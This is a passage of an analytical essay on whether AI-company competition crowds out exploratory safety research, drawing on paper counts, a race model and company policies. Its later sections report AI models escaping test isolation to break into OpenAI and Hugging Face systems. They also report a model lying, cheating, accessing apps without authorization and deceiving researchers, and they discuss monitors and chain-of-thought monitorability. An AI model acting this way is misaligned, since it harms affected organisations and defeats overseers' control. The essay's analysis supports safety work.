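OpenAI defends its reorganizations by arguing that safety staff have more influence when they work with the people who build the models. Chen told WIRED that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in 2024, when they called for a "very tight feedback loop" after Superalignment ended. When OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloe Bakalar, left in 2026, a spokesperson similarly said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team", according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Bakalar herself had told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never rely on one person as its moral center.

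Integration has several advantages. A flaw found while a model is still in training is easier to fix than one found a week before launch. Integration could also help exploratory research. Goldman notes that some of the best methods for controlling today's language models came from people who were studying future AGI, so each kind of work can inform the other. An executive who runs both research and safety also has the authority to give a safety team chips. Superalignment had its own name, its own leaders and a public promise, but it still couldn't get enough compute once Sutskever had lost his influence.

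The case for an independent team is that when safety and speed conflict, a vice president whose research organization is expected to deliver the next model has a reason to see a safety concern as manageable. Kokotajlo said that people's incentives also partly determine what counts as a reasonable view across a whole company, so it isn't surprising if companies conclude that the world is better off when they win the race. Making everyone responsible for safety may also leave no one whose job is to insist on it.

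An independent team also makes cuts easier to see. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, anyone could ask what had happened to its 25 remaining members and the 20 percent of compute it had been promised. If a research vice president gradually moves alignment researchers to launch work, there is no separate budget to compare with last year's and no team closure for the press to report.

These arguments are partly about different jobs. Independence matters most for the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release, because they may have to tell colleagues to wait. Exploratory researchers mainly need chips, time and access to new models, and they could get these inside a research organization if its leaders valued their work. The risk is that these resources would then depend on the leaders' priorities, which are most likely to change when a rival pulls ahead. A company could reduce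 that risk by keeping exploratory researchers in the research organization but giving them a fixed allocation of compute that the head of research can't reassign.

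## Do publication records show a squeeze on safety research?

Outsiders can count papers, though they can't see how AI companies divide their chips. The available counts don't show a squeeze on safety research. Published safety research has grown quickly since 2023, and companies' share of AI conference papers began to fall before ChatGPT came out. But most of these figures cover the whole field of AI, and none compares a company's safety papers before and after a competitive shock.

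### Five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six leading American universities. To find the papers on safety and reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "alignment", "bias" and "testing". About half the papers matched. An OpenAI language model then checked the matches and rejected roughly two-thirds of them, leaving 1,178.

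Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Each figure covers more than five years, so it can't show whether the companies' share fell after a particular shock.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, two of the study's eight categories. Their output in both sped up over the period, while their attention to bias declined. Only 4 percent of their generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts possible future catastrophes ahead of present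 harms. Researchers could hold that philosophy even at a company with no rivals.

Neither category matches the distinction between exploratory and release-bound work. In this study, alignment includes both making a chatbot more helpful and finding out whether a model might deceive people or seek power. A company could move all its alignment researchers from studying deception and power-seeking to improving helpfulness without changing its count of alignment papers.

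Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held back research for competitive reasons, which would fit its tighter publication rules. They also suggest that it had become less of a pure research laboratory since taking on Gemini. The fall was in generative AI papers overall, not in safety papers specifically.

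Output also dropped noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities don't face the competitive crises that companies do, and the field as a whole was growing. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 8,836 the year before. It would be surprising if three strong universities had really cut back on generative AI that year. Part of the fall may have occurred because the database was missing some of the newest papers. Secrecy could still explain why DeepMind's drop was the steepest.

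### An earlier count of 80 papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counting only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts themselves and put each paper in one category.

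Thirty-one papers, or 39 percent, were about better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations. Ten were about robustness, or making models behave well even with unusual inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total.

One paper, or 1 percent, was about model organisms. These are models that researchers build to misbehave so they can test safety methods on them. No papers were about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it doesn't share its developers' goals.

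The human feedback category also includes different kinds of work, such as the standard method for making chatbots helpful and OpenAI's experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The 19 interpretability papers are easier to classify, since most interpretability research is exploratory. These companies therefore published a fair amount of exploratory safety research in a period that included ChatGPT's release and Google's first code red. Because Delaney and colleagues report one total for the whole period, their figures don't show whether the companies would have published more without the race.

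Their count would be a useful baseline if someone repeated it with the same rules for the same companies. The counts from 2025 and 2026 mostly use different rules and cover the whole field.

### Growth across the field

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. It counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems as safety research. By this definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent.

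The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of papers went from 160 to 580. Google, Microsoft and Meta were racing to catch up with or exploit ChatGPT at about this time. The race didn't stop safety research from growing across the field, and it may have helped, because chatbots gave researchers new systems to study. Silva and Oduro link the growth of research on attacking and safeguarding language models to the spread of chatbots. But they didn't sort the papers by employer, so their figures can't show whether any particular company increased or cut its safety research.

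The mix of subjects also changed. The table below shows approximate numbers of papers, calculated from the percentages in Silva and Oduro, and leaves out some smaller groups.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacks, defenses, alignment training and evaluations | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
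| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Agent foundations is the most theoretical of these subjects and includes mathematical work on how an intelligent agent would reason and make decisions. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent because the number of papers on other safety subjects grew, while the number on agent foundations hardly changed. Silva and Oduro also warn that percentages are unstable for years with fewer than 50 safety papers, such as 2020. If the conferences had accepted three fewer papers on agent foundations that year, its share would have been about 10 percent.

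Theory's share of AI research has shrunk generally. Coakley and colleagues found that purely theoretical papers fell from 10 percent of conference papers in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024, because experimental work grew faster. As March would have expected, newcomers to safety research mostly chose subjects with quicker feedback. They may also have thought that agent foundations was unlikely to succeed. Both reasons could apply without a crisis at any company, and much of the work on agent foundations has come from outside the big AI companies.

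The subjects the three companies had neglected were also rare elsewhere. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found over six years, three were about model organisms and two about control. However, they left out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where a company would be likely to publish such work first. Their count therefore can't show whether companies have filled the gaps since 2024.

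*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of fast-growing research topics, found that mechanistic interpretability, one kind of exploratory work, grew 3.7-fold to reach 100 papers across three venues in 2025. The paper attributes this growth to the need to understand large models as people use them in medicine, law and national security. If that is right, the success of AI products can increase demand for exploratory safety research, at least across the field as a whole.

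How fast safety research has grown depends heavily on how it is defined. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from several of the same conferences and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, a rise from 9 to 12 percent of all papers. Silva and Oduro found only 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined. Between 2022 and 2025, safety research therefore grew about threefold by the first count and at least tenfold by the second. Silva and Oduro also applied their first screening to 1,882 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classed as safety research. It classed only 27 percent of them as safety research, 31 percent as work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems, 32 percent as general machine learning and the rest as ethics.

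### Companies at AI conferences

Companies' involvement in AI research has also declined. Competition after ChatGPT could have prolonged the decline, but the decline began before ChatGPT came out. Coakley and colleagues analyzed 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top conferences with funding from large technology companies fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022.

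A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's share would have had to fall by about 45 percent before its number of papers dropped.

Companies may also have changed where and with whom they publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* suggests that they are turning to cheaper and faster outlets than conferences. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that joint papers by companies and universities had been increasing since 2017 and 2018, in number and as a share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the ten companies with the most papers in that study, so industry-wide trends are weak evidence about two of the companies that matter most for the claim.

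Coakley and colleagues think companies may have become more reluctant to publish research close to a product as AI has become more profitable. Since 2018, industry papers have more often included details that help others repeat the work. One possible explanation, they say, is that the remaining papers are essentially academic research, whose code and data no longer give the company an advantage. If so, companies under commercial pressure would stop publishing product research first, and exploratory safety papers would be among the last to disappear.

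### What the counts miss

Secrecy can even make a company's safety research appear to grow while it shrinks. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, 16 of them about safety. It then cuts its safety research, publishes only 12 safety papers, and keeps half of its other 84 papers secret. It now publishes 54 papers, and safety's share has risen from 16 to 22 percent.

Safety research can also go unpublished. Delaney and colleagues note that some safety methods also make models more useful, so publishing them would help competitors. Details of a defense could help attackers get around it, and some researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper. Other public information doesn't fill the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their main models in 2025, after improving the year before. It also found no standardized data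 for tracking progress over time on explainability, fairness or privacy.

Publication delays make it hard to match papers to a crisis. A conference paper often appears half a year or more after it is submitted, and the research may have taken a year before that. If OpenAI canceled a project during its code red in December 2025, the resulting paper might not have been due until late 2026 or 2027. In the meantime, papers from earlier projects would keep coming out. Superalignment published its best-known experiment in December 2023, although most of Kahn's sources said its access to compute had worsened the month before, so the team would have looked productive to anyone counting papers that winter.

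Databases miss a lot of company research. OpenAlex, the main database that Strauss and colleagues used, had no papers from Anthropic, so they took Anthropic's research from its website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta. Even then, they seem to have missed the full version of one of OpenAI's most influential alignment papers, which has about 13,000 citations. Delaney and colleagues left some relevant papers out of the first version of their study because of a coding error, which they later corrected.

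Researchers don't agree on what counts as one piece of research either. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, found 424 articles on the news and research pages of OpenAI's website over nearly the same period. Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among its authors and credited OpenAI with 64 generative AI papers for 2020 to early 2025. Safety shares based on these different totals aren't comparable.

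The LessWrong post also used 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023, so the post has no DeepMind papers from before Google's first code red. A language model sorted everything by title alone, and a title may not be enough to tell a safety paper from a paper on improving a model.

OpenAI also changes its labels. Wilfley and colleagues found that it first tagged its 2023 article *Planning for AGI and beyond* as "Safety & Alignment", but had changed the tag to "Safety" by 2025. OpenAI's news page had two articles tagged "Safety" from 2022, 13 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 11 from the first half of 2025. Since OpenAI can retag old articles, these numbers partly reflect how it describes its work today.

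OpenAI's interest in safety appears to rise or fall depending on which words are counted. Wilfley and colleagues counted 384 uses of "safe" and related words in the company's web articles in 2023 and 687 in 2024, the year it closed Superalignment. They counted 57 uses of "alignment" in 2022 and 40 in 2024.

A reorganization can also change a company's paper count without changing its research. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain's papers until Brain merged with DeepMind in April 2023, then counted the whole merged laboratory's papers. A Brain researcher who published safety papers at a steady rate would have added to DeepMind's total only after the merger. The merger, which was part of Google's response to ChatGPT, could therefore have made Google's safety output appear to increase.

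### From 20 papers to 15

Suppose a company publishes 20 exploratory safety papers in one quarter, declares a code red, and publishes 15 in the next. That 25 percent drop could be chance. If papers come out independently at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of a quarterly count is the square root of the average. For an average of 20, that is about 4.5 papers, so a quarter with 15 is only slightly more than one standard deviation below average.

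The first quarter's 20 papers could also have been partly luck. A fairer test is to take the 35 papers from both quarters and calculate how they would divide if nothing had changed, with each paper equally likely to fall in either quarter. The second quarter would get 15 or fewer papers 25 percent of the time, and the two quarters would differ by at least five papers, in either direction, half the time.

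| Papers before | Papers after | Fall | Chance of a fall at least this large if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in a quarter | 15 in a quarter | 25% | 25% |
| 20 in a quarter | 10 in a quarter | 50% | 5% |
| 80 in a year | 60 in a year | 25% | 5% |

Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if output halved in a single quarter or stayed 25% lower for a year. Papers also appear more unevenly than this model assumes, because conference deadlines bunch them together and one project can produce several at once. Chance alone can therefore cause larger falls than the table suggests.

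Most companies publish far fewer than 20 safety papers a quarter. The 80 papers in Delaney and colleagues' study work out to about 2.6 per company per quarter. At that rate, a company would by chance publish none in about one quarter out of 13.

### A before-and-after comparison

A more informative study would compare companies that had just suffered a competitive shock with companies that had not. For example, it could follow exploratory safety papers from OpenAI and Anthropic for a year or more before and after OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3. The basic calculation is:

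effect of the shock = change at the company in crisis − change at the other companies

If OpenAI's output fell by 25 percent while the other companies' output rose by 10 percent, the estimated effect would be −35 percentage points. Subtracting the other companies' change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the companies equally, such as a new conference or a general boom in safety research.

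Repeating the calculation for OpenAI's other exploratory research would test whether the crisis hurt safety research in particular. If that research also fell by 35 points relative to the other companies, the code red hurt exploration in general. If it fell by only 10 points, safety research suffered more, which would support the claim. The study should also count release-bound papers and safety reports separately, since a company could publish more of these during a crisis.

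To avoid the problems with existing counts, researchers would need to choose their definitions and time periods before looking at the results. They could collect papers from company websites, preprint servers and conferences, remove duplicates, and date each paper by its first public appearance. People who didn't know the company or the date could then classify the papers from their full text. The post-shock period should start several months after the shock, so that work already under way has time to come out.

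It would be difficult to find companies unaffected by the shock. Google's success with Gemini 3 threatened OpenAI, but it may have threatened Anthropic too, and Google itself could have moved researchers to extend its lead. If every company cut exploratory safety research at once, comparing them would hide the effect. Universities could be a second comparison group, though academics' output also depends on which models companies let them study.

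The small number of papers would also make a squeeze hard to detect. In Delaney and colleagues' study, the three companies together averaged about 31 safety papers a year. That total would have to drop to about 18 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers could pool data from several shocks at several companies, but code reds only months apart leave few calm periods for comparison.

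Tracking individual researchers would add information that paper counts lack. One could list everyone who published exploratory safety work at a company in the two years before a shock, then check whether each person later published more safety research, was listed as a contributor to a new product model, or left the company. This could reveal that researchers had moved from an interpretability team to a chatbot team even while papers on the interpretability team's earlier work were still coming out.

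None of the studies above makes this kind of comparison. Strauss and colleagues chart safety research by year, but not around particular crises. A researcher could start with Delaney and colleagues' public list of papers, which covers almost a year before ChatGPT's release and 20 months after it. The list would need Google Brain's earlier papers, so that the merger didn't look like a rise in safety research, and papers from after July 2024, to cover the alarms over DeepSeek, Gemini 3 and Claude.

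## When does safety research survive or grow during a race?

Published safety research grew quickly after 2023, while AI companies were racing one another, so a race doesn't always crowd it out. Safety research seems most likely to survive when it also improves a product, or when a company can't train or release its next model without it. Other safety research depends on leaders who value it for its own sake, or on outside funding.

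### The race model

Game theory gives one reason to expect a race to lower safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins:

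score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

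se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous. Enmity lowers safety because it makes losing worse. A larger μ raises safety because cutting corners can't make up for a big gap in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

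| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The leader can therefore raise its safety only to Δ/e before the second team would rather overtake it. If e is 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader's safety also falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent.

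In the model, a shrinking lead is the closest equivalent to a competitive shock. AI companies can see one another's scores in public rankings, so this version of the model probably fits them better than the one in which no one has any information.

Adding rivals to a race sometimes lowers the risk. This happens when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

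The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it leaves out research. Each team chooses its precautions once, for one project, and only one team wins. Real companies release a series of AI systems, and a company that neglects research this year may have worse safeguards next year. The model is therefore a better guide to rushed pre-release testing than to exploratory safety research.

### What changes if safety improves the product

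In the scoring formula, safety can only slow a team down. Some safety research also makes a model better, and the formula is easy to adjust for this. Suppose each unit of safety adds b units of capability:

score = c − s + bs

Cutting safety by ε now raises a team's score by only (1 − b)ε, so the same reasoning as before gives s = μ/(en(1 − b)). With five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 and b = 0, safety is 0.4. Raising b to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. If b is 0.6, the teams take every precaution, even though each still regards a rival's success as a disaster.

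The commercial benefit of safety research varies by topic. Delaney and colleagues note that training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Research on whether a future model might hide its goals has almost no commercial benefit for now. A company under pressure therefore has good reason to choose the first kind of project over the second.

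### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Besides counting papers, Delaney and colleagues asked why an AI company might fund each kind of safety research. They considered whether the work would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. They left out the values of leaders and staff, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise. The table summarizes their 2024 reasoning on seven topics.

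| Topic | Reasons for a company to do it | Reasons not to | Expected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | More helpful models, fewer offensive answers | Some methods are years from use | No large fall; companies favor methods that pay off soon |
| Safety evaluations | Legal requirements, public reassurance | A failed test looks bad | No large fall |
| Interpretability | Attracts technical staff, may lead to better models | Customers hardly notice it | No large fall |
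| Control | Might make it possible to use an untrustworthy model | Suggests that the company's models are untrustworthy | Some growth if outsiders show it works |
| Power-seeking | Legal liability for accidents | Limits on AI agents make them less useful | Some growth if models start to behave this way |
| Model organisms | Better evidence about deception | May alarm the public and invite regulation or lawsuits | Little growth |
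| Safety by design | Might give stronger guarantees | Long-term, and little help to current models | Little growth |

Safety by design, which means building AI in ways that make it easier to prove safe, is vulnerable to cuts during a race. This work includes agent foundations. Research on how several AI systems behave together is also vulnerable. If two companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company to blame, so neither gains much by preventing it.

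A race probably won't hurt all exploratory safety research equally. Interpretability is exploratory, but companies have some commercial reason to fund it because understanding a model may help them improve it. A company that builds deliberately deceptive models to test its safety methods gets no such benefit, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later use the results to show that the company knew about a danger.

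Incentives also affect the quality of evaluation research. A company gains from passing a safety test whether the test is hard or easy, so it may prefer one its models are likely to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought outsiders should fund research on evaluations even though companies already do a lot of it.

These are arguments about motives and don't show what any executive decided. They included a testable prediction that companies would have a more immediate reason to study dangerous, power-seeking behavior if AI models became capable enough to show it.

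### After the Hugging Face breach

Something like this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

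OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

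OpenAI was trailing Anthropic at the time, and in the race model, a team in that position has little reason to slow down. A visible failure can give it one. In the model, a disaster comes only at the end of the race and harms every team equally, but the breach happened during the race and embarrassed OpenAI in particular.

Most of the extra work applied known methods more widely. OpenAI isolated risky experiments from the internet, tested its defenses continuously and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors flag a serious violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also trained its models to be more honest about their actions and limits. These measures protect the models that OpenAI is building now, so they are much closer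 to release-bound work than to exploratory research. This fits Cyert and March's theory, which implies that a security failure prompts a search for better security.

The new monitoring also uses a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20 percent to the compute used to run the models in the activity it covers. For example, if monitored activity takes 30 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring needs another 6. If the company has 15 discretionary units and takes all 6 from them, it loses 40 percent of its discretionary compute. A safety incident can therefore reduce the compute available for exploratory research, including exploratory safety research, as much as competition from a rival can.

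The security measures may have directly interrupted alignment research. Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. An alignment experiment on an AI agent would usually need both. The company then moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which is evidence that it prioritized this research. Many other experiments were still on hold in August.

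Exploratory research probably still benefits somewhat. The first stage of the new monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. These detectors build on research into models' internals that few products needed a few years ago. OpenAI now relies on them every day, so it has a reason to fund better ones. The company also said it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but gave no figures for staff or compute.

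### A model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had also tried to deceive the company's researchers.

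OpenAI lost a product because of the decision, at a time when it was releasing models very quickly. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so the delay was short.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a model shows that safety work tied to a release had some influence on release decisions, even in a race, but not that exploratory research gained anything. Fixing deception in one model might require new research or only another round of training with better rewards.

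A more lasting change could come from a rule that OpenAI proposed on the day it announced the delay. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases a "north star" but admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be hard. If a company couldn't train without one, gaps in its knowledge of how to detect deception would delay its next model, giving managers a strong reason to fund research that might close them.

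Politics may explain part of OpenAI's caution. Little more than a week before OpenAI announced the August slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they didn't slow down, according to TechSpot. The September delay came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had good safety reasons for both decisions, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much a breach would have changed without pressure from politicians.

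Longer-term research did continue that autumn. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that holds, this kind of monitoring will catch less as models improve. OpenAI published this unwelcome finding just after expanding its monitoring.

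In the same month, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which found that a single neuron in a model rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The finding may make models easier to interpret, but no particular launch seems likely to depend on it. Both papers are evidence that exploratory safety research survived a year of intense competition, though the researchers may have started the work well before that year's crises.

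### Anthropic

Anthropic is the strongest evidence against the view that competition drives out exploratory safety research. It competes with OpenAI and Google for customers and chips, yet it has published a great deal of this research. Delaney and colleagues credited it with 12 interpretability papers between January 2022 and July 2024, more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. Its researchers also pioneered work on model organisms, the topic that seems to benefit a company least.

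Delaney and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's values and history explained its focus on interpretability better than general corporate incentives did. They thought Anthropic might also continue its research on model organisms against its commercial interest. A reputation for safety research also has commercial value, because it attracts staff. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, where he continued his research on using AI to help with alignment. Andrea Vallone later made the same move. Some of the work that OpenAI cut or frustrated therefore moved to a competitor, so counting only one company's losses would exaggerate the loss to the field.

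Anthropic hasn't faced quite the same test as its rivals. In 2026 OpenAI and Google were raising alarms about Anthropic's success in coding, and under the race model, a company with a comfortable lead should be more careful. Stronger evidence would be figures for the staff and compute of Anthropic's exploratory teams before and after a rival clearly overtook it.

Competition changed Anthropic's commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it expects to need as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if competitors didn't, and separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the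 least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

This argument may be correct. In the race model, a team that becomes safer on its own makes a less careful team more likely to win. But every company can make the same argument about the others, which is how a race to the bottom works. OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

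The revised policy covers when to stop training. The change doesn't itself cut any research budget, but it could weaken exploratory research indirectly. Under a firm promise to stop, an unsolved safety problem can delay a company's most valuable project, so executives have a reason to fund research on it years in advance. That reason is weaker if the company may go ahead anyway. Anthropic's continued publishing suggests the change had little effect by November 2026, although nine months is a short time in research.

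### Money from outside

Outside funders can support the topics that companies have least reason to pay for. Delaney and colleagues note that the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, which are part of the safety-by-design category. Companies also support independent research through the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

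An executive who needs chips for a chatbot can't divert a grant made to a university. These grants work best for research that doesn't require the newest models, which includes much of interpretability. Outside teams studying how the most advanced models behave still depend on companies for access. Companies may also do less safety research themselves if somebody else pays for it, so funders have to guess what the companies would have done anyway.

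Outside funding doesn't fully remove the pressure of the race either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit and long a leading supporter of agent foundations, moved away from the field because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting results in time. The institute had no product to defend, but the speed of AI progress was enough to make slow research look less worthwhile.

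### Joint projects between companies

If companies shared the cost of safety research, none of them would fall behind the others by doing it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports with one another and agreeing to pause at certain thresholds. Pooling compute for safety work would help exploratory research most directly, because a company in a crisis couldn't easily take back chips it had promised to a joint project.

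So far, AI companies have talked about cooperating on safety more than they have done it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot project in 2025. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share safety information, but few details of how they share it are public. Companies also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A joint decision to delay a product could look like a plan to limit supply. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

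Felstead cites the race model to support the claim that cooperation reduces danger by reducing enmity. The model implies this, but the effect of enmity is one of its assumptions, not a measured result. No study has shown that a joint project kept safety researchers at work through a code red.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove that their safeguards work before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, says that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, and that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If rivals accepted such a check, they would all need research on monitoring to move ahead. But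 the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass, and a weak check would require little new research.

### Legal duties

Laws have already changed what AI companies document about their practices. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them, even when a rival has released a better chatbot.

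The legal duties mostly protect safety work tied to model releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices beyond what the law requires to the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change at will. Delaney and colleagues doubted that a law could require high-risk foundational research, since a regulator can check whether a company ran a test but can hardly order it to make a discovery.

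A law can still create demand for research by requiring a result that nobody yet knows how to achieve. For example, rules that make companies explain an AI system's decisions would give them a reason to invest in interpretability. The same rules might discourage that investment if companies fear that progress in interpretability will encourage governments to pass stricter ones. Lawmakers may also drop a requirement that companies can't meet. A Chinese draft regulation in 2023 required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version left this out, probably because no existing system could comply.

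### Published figures

Publishing the staff and compute of exploratory safety teams would make cuts visible, though it wouldn't stop an executive from making them. OpenAI pledged compute to its Superalignment team but published no such record. There is no direct evidence that disclosure protects research, because no leading company has published these figures regularly enough to test it.

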